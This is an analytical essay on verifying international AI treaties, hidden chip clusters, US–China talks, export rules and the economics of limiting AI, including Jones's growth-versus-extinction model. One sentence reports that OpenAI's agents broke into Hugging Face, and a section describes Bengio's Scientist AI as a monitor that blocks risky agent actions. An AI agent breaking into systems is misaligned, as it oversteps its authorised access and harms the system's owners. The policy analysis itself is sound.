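*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence that states could combine. Three come from people: informants, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three come from features inside AI chips, devices that copy data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A tamper-resistant chip could record the programs it ran, and inspectors could compare that record with the owner's declaration without seeing the model.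 A more ambitious design would block forbidden jobs.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and site visits | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now, if the owner gives access |
| Informants, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Usable now, but results depend on people talking |
| Power and other sensors | Undeclared chips, or work that doesn't match the declaration | Needs tamper-proof sensors and better analysis |
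| Devices on the network | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs new equipment and testing |
| Security features in chips | Which programs ran | Basic versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |

Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but thought a state could probably get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers had done much more work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise reports that building controls into chips may take several years. Existing chips would need new equipment around them or constant human supervision. Verification would therefore depend mostly on inspectors and spies for the first years of a treaty.

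MIRI's plan also looks weaker now than when it appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues focused on training because running the models of the time did not seem able to advance AI research much. By late 2026, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. A data centre that trained no new models could therefore still help design better methods, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from ordinary programming on the same chips.

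### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI gets cheaper to build. They cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Someone who gathered 1% of those would have 33,600 chips, more than twice as many as the laboratory in the example needs. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already entered China this way.

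Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the data centres that hold about 15% of the total, but it looked only for large ones and used public sources, so an intelligence agency would find more.

The next table uses estimates by Scher and colleagues of how long different clusters would take to reach MIRI's ban on training.

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Best ways to find it |
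|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, informants |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | The same, but less reliably |

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The laboratory's 13,900 chips would put it just above that size, but it would fall below if it used half as many chips for twice as long. A state might also try to hide a site from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal it.

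Better algorithms make monitoring harder because they reduce the number of chips a project needs. If efficiency triples every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will escape reliable detection by satellite in just over two years, or in less than nine months at the faster pace Anthropic considers possible. MIRI's research ban is meant to slow this process, but a small team can work on algorithms with ordinary computers. A single discovery could also undo several years of monitoring. By one estimate, the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

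Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, and the hidden chips would gradually wear out. This is a strong reason to start tracking chips before states agree on a treaty, because each year of untracked sales adds to the number inspectors would later have to find.

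### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls do nothing about an open-weight model that people have already copied. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using it. Their draft limits only how much more the model may be trained, and a cluster small enough to stay unregistered could still do a useful amount of training.

Open-weight models also weaken a national approval regime. Suppose an American regulator refuses to let a company release a model that is good at hacking, and six months later a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a similar one. The refusal gave hospitals and banks six more months to repair their systems, which may be worthwhile, but criminals can now download the Chinese model.

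American companies already depend on such models. In November, according to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models. Congress could forbid companies to use unapproved foreign models, and most large companies would obey, but it couldn't realistically stop individuals from downloading them. The only effective time to act is before a model is published, and only China can do that for a Chinese model. An agreement to test models before releasing their weights would be much narrower than MIRI's treaty and might suit both governments, since a Chinese open-weight model can help criminals in China as easily as in the United States.

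### The missile treaty of 1987

Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that countries had agreed to a landmark nuclear treaty in the 1980s, when relations were at least as bad as they are now. He probably meant the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the US and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, destroying 2,692 by 1991. Each side let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a former missile factory around the clock, and weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

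The treaty shows that rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections when both fear the same disaster. Its methods would also work at the gates of a chip factory, but they would work much less well inside a data centre. Inspectors can recognise a missile whatever its owner says about it, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that they would find no physical trace in a data centre that separates permitted computing from forbidden computing.

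AI differs from the missiles in three other important ways. Private companies own most AI chips and earn money from them every day, whereas governments owned the missiles. One hidden superintelligence might change the balance of power, which a few hidden missiles would not have done. And each year developers can build an equally capable AI with about a third of the computing power, while missile builders found no such savings in materials. Even with its advantages, the treaty ended in 2019, when the US withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

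### Where governments stand in December 2026

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about a ban. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements.

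In its own account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader than Bessent's version. But both countries could honour either wording while racing to build superintelligence, because neither limits what a laboratory may develop. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path that starts with joint declarations and secure channels, moves on to annual disclosures about data centres and notice of large training runs, and only then introduces limits. The two governments are still near the start of that path.

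Meanwhile, the US has tightened its controls on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by renting chips in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre abroad now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

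This could reduce how much the US loses by restraining its own AI development. The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to such data centres. With a longer lead, the US could have a slower approval process without falling behind. But the rule restricts who can use the chips, not what they use them for, so an American company can still use the same chips in Malaysia to pursue superintelligence. The rule also gives China another reason to make its own chips in factories that foreign inspectors cannot enter.

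Baker and colleagues suggest a trade that might serve both countries better. If the US could verify how Chinese companies used exported chips, it could sell more chips without giving up its security aims. Licences under the new rule would be a practical way to try this. For example, the US could approve a data centre in Singapore that served Chinese customers if the centre agreed to report large training runs and admit inspectors. China would be more likely to accept the arrangement if American data centres followed the same rules.

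## How much of AI's economic benefit would survive, and at what cost?

Governments will accept limits on AI more readily if most of its benefits survive. ControlAI assumes that most would, because specialised AI can provide them. Whether this is right depends on which kinds of system produced the recent gains and whether future gains need stronger systems.

### What narrow systems have achieved

AlphaFold's best-known result comes from a 2020 contest in which teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best team.

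Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, according to a 2023 paper in *Science*. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Training it took four weeks on 32 chips, or at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. The European weather centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025, and says each AI forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy.

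The medical evidence is unusually good because it comes from a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women. For half of them, AI software scored each breast scan for risk, and the score was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read it. With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and did 44% less reading. Finding more cancers does not prove that fewer women will die, but a follow-up found that cancers between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

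None of these systems needed a general-purpose model, and none is anywhere near superintelligence. However, the studies measured accuracy, speed and detection, and estimates of how much the systems add to national income are still mostly forecasts.

### What general-purpose models have achieved

In October 2026 Microsoft announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that uses several AI agents to play a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 22% for physicians without reference materials and 36% for physicians with them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These figures appear in a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

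The comparison somewhat favors the system because the physicians were generalists working alone. A hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The simulation also did not establish whether patients would do better with the system, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft is now studying the system with real patients at a Boston hospital.

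The medical system does a narrow job, but Сизов reports that much of the improvement came from stronger versions of the general-purpose models it runs on, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A product that looks like specialised medical AI can therefore depend on models that a strict law would restrict.

Scientists also use a mixture of general-purpose and specialised models. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They used general-purpose models for analysis, coding and drafting papers, and specialised models for predictions, data and classification. The two kinds complement each other, so removing one would make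 the other less useful.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. They also found that 98% of their survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast. Both studies have authors who work for the companies that sell the models.

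Self-reported time savings can also be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

Results in software are easier to check because people can see whether the finished program works. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running programs, from one programming language to another. The job involved about 535,000 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months and spent about $120,000 on AI, according to Engineer's Codex. The engineer who did most of the work guessed that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

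### Which gains would survive which rule?

How much of AI's economic benefit would survive depends heavily on what a government forbids. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow all less capable systems. A freeze would let people keep using today's general-purpose models but forbid more capable ones. A third kind of rule would limit general-purpose models to tasks that a regulator had approved.

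| Gain | Ban on superintelligence | Freeze at today's level | General models confined to set tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures, weather forecasts, breast screening | Survives | Survives, and can improve if the freeze exempts narrow AI | Survives |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system | Survives | Survives, but loses gains from stronger underlying models | Survives if diagnosis is an approved task |
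| Scientists' time savings | Survive | Survive | Partly survive; unplanned analysis and coding are hard to list in advance |
| Large software rewrites | Survive | Survive | Survive only if the rule allows agents to write code with little supervision |

A pure ban would preserve almost all the benefits AI has delivered so far. The freeze also keeps every gain in the table and gives up only future improvements. Confining general models would sacrifice the most existing benefits, and it would reduce the danger less than it seems to, because a developer would still have to train the full model before restricting what customers could do with it.

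The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any of these rules, because its list of forbidden traits probably covers some leading models already in use. This strengthens the objection from the technology think tank ITIF, whose president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside work on more capable systems.

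Castro is right that a law that took away working models would cause real and immediate losses. But his argument is less convincing against a ban on superintelligence alone, because the tangible benefits come from systems that such a ban would leave alone. The benefits of superintelligence, like its dangers, are forecasts, so anyone who discounts the dangers because nobody has observed them should also discount the benefits.

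### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Some researchers want to get more from limited systems instead of just accepting the lost economic benefits. Aguirre proposes Tool AI, his name for powerful systems that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Such tools clearly work, but customers may not be content with them, because autonomy is often what saves time. A company whose AI can act will usually beat a rival whose AI can only advise, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

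An engineer who had to read all 535,000 lines of the Bun rewrite before accepting them, at 300 lines an hour, would need about 1,780 hours, or 45 working weeks. The AI finished the rewrite in 11 days. Approving each major stage would take far less time, but the engineer would understand less of what she was approving. Much of the value of a Tool AI rule therefore depends on how good the methods for checking AI's work become. Business plans and new theories lack the automatic tests that software has.

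Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his co-authors made a different proposal in a 2025 paper. Their system, Scientist AI, would try to explain the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might account for the data. Another would weigh those theories to answer questions, and would report how uncertain it was. If two theories explained a patient's symptoms equally well, the system should give both instead of picking the one the doctor seemed to prefer.

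Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to supervise ordinary agents. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposed would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. This could preserve some of the benefits of autonomy that Tool AI lacks.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and contains no experiment in which a Scientist AI matches a leading model. Weighing many theories for every question could also take a lot of computing power. Even if the design works, a user could turn the system into an agent by automatically repeating two steps: asking which action would best achieve some goal, then carrying out the answer. So access to a very capable Scientist AI would still need controls.

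Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to allow a Scientist AI. Because the US bill compares AI with human performance, it would ban a Scientist AI that outperformed people in most areas of mental work, even if it had no goals. Aguirre's scheme would treat such a system more leniently because it lacks autonomy. If legislators want developers to invest in Scientist AI, their definition of banned AI should exclude it.

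### Does capability or adoption set the pace?

A freeze would sacrifice little economic benefit for some years if society is slow to use the AI it already has. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capability will. Its example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years.

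Suppose a research project takes ten months, five at a desk and five in a laboratory. An AI that doubles the speed of the desk work shortens the project to seven and a half months. An AI that does the desk work a hundred times faster shortens it to just over five. The weaker system therefore provides about half of the stronger one's time saving, and the next few doublings in speed provide most of the rest. Faster desk work cannot shorten the project below five months, because the laboratory work still takes that long.

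There is some evidence of such a bottleneck. About 41% of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory.

A supporter of faster development could reply that superintelligence would remove the bottleneck, for instance by running robotic laboratories or predicting trial results. This is possible, but regulators and patients would still have to trust the predictions. Kapoor and colleagues think people should work on such bottlenecks directly, and ask whether simulation could replace some drug testing. These reforms would also increase the benefits of today's AI, so they would be worth more under a freeze than without one.

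Their argument does not show that the dangers will arrive as slowly as the benefits. A hospital has to buy a diagnostic system, train its staff and change its routines before patients benefit. OpenAI's agents needed no such cooperation to break into Hugging Face. If benefits depend on institutions adopting AI and some harms do not, a pause in capabilities could delay those harms more than it delays the benefits.

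The British argument for regulation also depends on adoption. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AI could make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trust it. That figure is the top of a range based on OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The same method would give a low estimate of about £120 billion.

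The £400 billion is a forecast of what AI might add, and the committee did not calculate how much of it depends on safety rules. Its reasoning is plausible, since incidents like those of 2026 could make a hospital or bank hesitate to adopt AI. If better rules raised the gain from 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year, the economy would be about £30 billion larger after ten years. But if rules slowed adoption and lowered the gain by 0.1 points, the loss would be nearly as large, so the forecast can't show whether a particular law would help growth.

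### Jones's model of growth and extinction

If superintelligence could make people vastly richer, it might seem worth a large risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model to find out how large. In the first version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person at a growth rate *g* but has a yearly probability *δ* of killing everyone. If society runs it for *T* years:

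consumption = today's consumption × exp(*gT*)

chance of survival = exp(−*δT*)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, ten years of AI would multiply consumption by about 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as the expected loss, *δ* × *v*, is less than the gain, *g*. Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Jones puts these at about $250,000 and $40,000 in the United States, so *v* is roughly 6. At the start, the expected loss is 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead.

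As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them. Society should stop when *v* reaches *g* ÷ *δ*, which is 10 in this example. How soon that happens depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption grows. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if *γ* is 1, a quarter if *γ* is 2, and an eighth if *γ* is 3.

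If *γ* is 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, for *v* to rise from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, during which the cumulative chance of extinction reaches 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. If *γ* is 2, Jones's formula becomes *v* = 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and *v* reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. That takes four and a half years at the same growth rate.

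| *γ* | Best time to run the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gain. Society should then not run the AI at all, whatever the value of *γ* in the table. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, so the result only shows how much the decision can depend on a difference in risk that nobody can currently measure.

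### Why medicine matters so much

In a second version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, assuming that growth would otherwise be 2% a year and that 1% of people die each year.

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
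| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much it can improve anybody's life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones (2025) summed up the reason in conference slides: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." In the model, people care about their total risk of dying, whatever the cause.

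This makes ControlAI's premise about specialised medicine more important than any claim about growth. Jones compares a dangerous AI with no advanced AI, but his formula can also be used to evaluate narrower AI, which legislators could choose instead. When *γ* is 2, the value of a future is proportional to 7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*), where *r* is the yearly death rate plus 1% for impatience and *g* is the yearly growth rate. The ordinary future scores 325 and the dangerous AI with halved mortality scores 458. Since 325 is 71% of 458, a risk of up to 29% is worth taking.

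If narrower AI could also safely halve the death rate while growth stayed at 2%, that future would score 438, or 96% of 458. The highest acceptable risk would then fall from 29% to about 4%. If narrower AI achieved only half of that reduction in deaths, the highest acceptable risk would be about 18%. These technologies are hypothetical, and no existing system has come close to halving the death rate. But the comparison shows that most of the economic case for taking the risk disappears if the medical gains are available another way.

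The model also implies that if a dangerous AI would halve the death rate, waiting a year would expose each person to an extra 0.5% chance of dying. To be worthwhile, a one-year pause would therefore have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point, and somewhat more if lost income is counted. A pause would not achieve this if nobody learned how to make AI safer during it.

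Giving future generations more weight in the model lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI only makes people richer. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, it rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject that assumption, and they would accept less risk.

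### How much is safety worth?

A related question is how much society should spend to reduce the risk if AI development goes ahead. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

Society shouldn't spend all of that, because some of the risk may be impossible to remove. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes in its main example that the risk within ten years is 1%, that spending could eliminate half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. This example puts no value on future generations.

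Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, they justified spending 8.1% of GDP a year, and 65% of them justified at least 1%. In 33%, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, no spending would be worthwhile if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

These figures give a rough way to judge the cost of a freeze. If a freeze lowered growth by half a percentage point a year, output would be about 5% lower after ten years and nearly 3% lower on average over the decade. That is a very large cost, but well below Jones's average. That cost would be justified only if the freeze reduced the risk about as effectively as his hypothetical spending. A freeze that developers could easily evade, or that moved their work abroad, would reduce the risk much less for about the same cost.

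### Compliance costs, small firms and open models

Existing laws cost much less. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost about €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Both forecasts predate the final version of the Act.

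Nearly all of that money would come from makers of narrow systems such as recruitment software, so the estimates are of little use for judging the cost of rules to prevent loss of control.

For frontier developers, most of the cost of transparency laws is staff. If a company hired 20 people at $500,000 each to write its safety framework, test its models and report incidents, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company just at California's threshold of $500 million and 0.05% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Developers would probably do much of this work without the laws.

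Fixed costs are harder on small companies. A quality-management system that costs €200,000 takes a tenth of the yearly revenue of a firm that earns €2 million. The Free State Foundation (2026), a US think tank that favours light regulation, made this argument against a federal bill with licensing requirements, predicting that established developers might cope but start-ups would suffer more. The prediction is reasonable for a law that requires every developer to get a licence, but it hardly applies to California's SB 53 or the SB 27 bill, which spare small companies most of their duties.

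Open-weight developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a law that requires both would effectively ban them from publishing their models. Universities and small businesses would then lose cheap models that they can run and adapt on their own machines.

In a debate on a House of Lords committee's report, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), a speaker urged ministers to avoid policies that limit open-source AI or exclude smaller innovators. The committee shared this concern but still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, as long as the tests were proportionate. The law could meet both aims by letting developers publish weaker models freely and requiring thorough tests only for models whose release could do serious and irreversible harm.

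### Delay and lost investment

A pause would delay some discoveries by less than its own length. If AI stopped producing new drug candidates, a laboratory that can test ten a month and has 120 waiting could continue for a year before it ran out of work. Patients would still lose something if a stronger model would have found a better candidate and moved it to the front of the queue. In fields without a backlog, such as software or mathematics, the delay would begin almost at once.

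A ban on superintelligence could also reduce the computing power available for the AI it still allows. For example, investors in a $10 billion data centre might expect to earn $7 billion from today's kinds of AI, but see a 10% chance of earning $60 billion instead if superintelligence arrives. They would build it because their expected earnings average $12.3 billion. A credible ban would cut that to $7 billion, which is less than the data centre costs, so they would not build it. Hospitals and scientists who would have rented the same chips for ordinary work would then have fewer to choose from and may pay more.

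The numbers are invented, and the investors' loss differs from society's because their $60 billion leaves out the risk to everyone else. Chips that companies have already bought would remain available and might become cheaper for narrower uses. If a shortage followed, a government could pay for some of the missing capacity. In this example, a subsidy of just over $3 billion would make the data centre worth building for today's AI alone.
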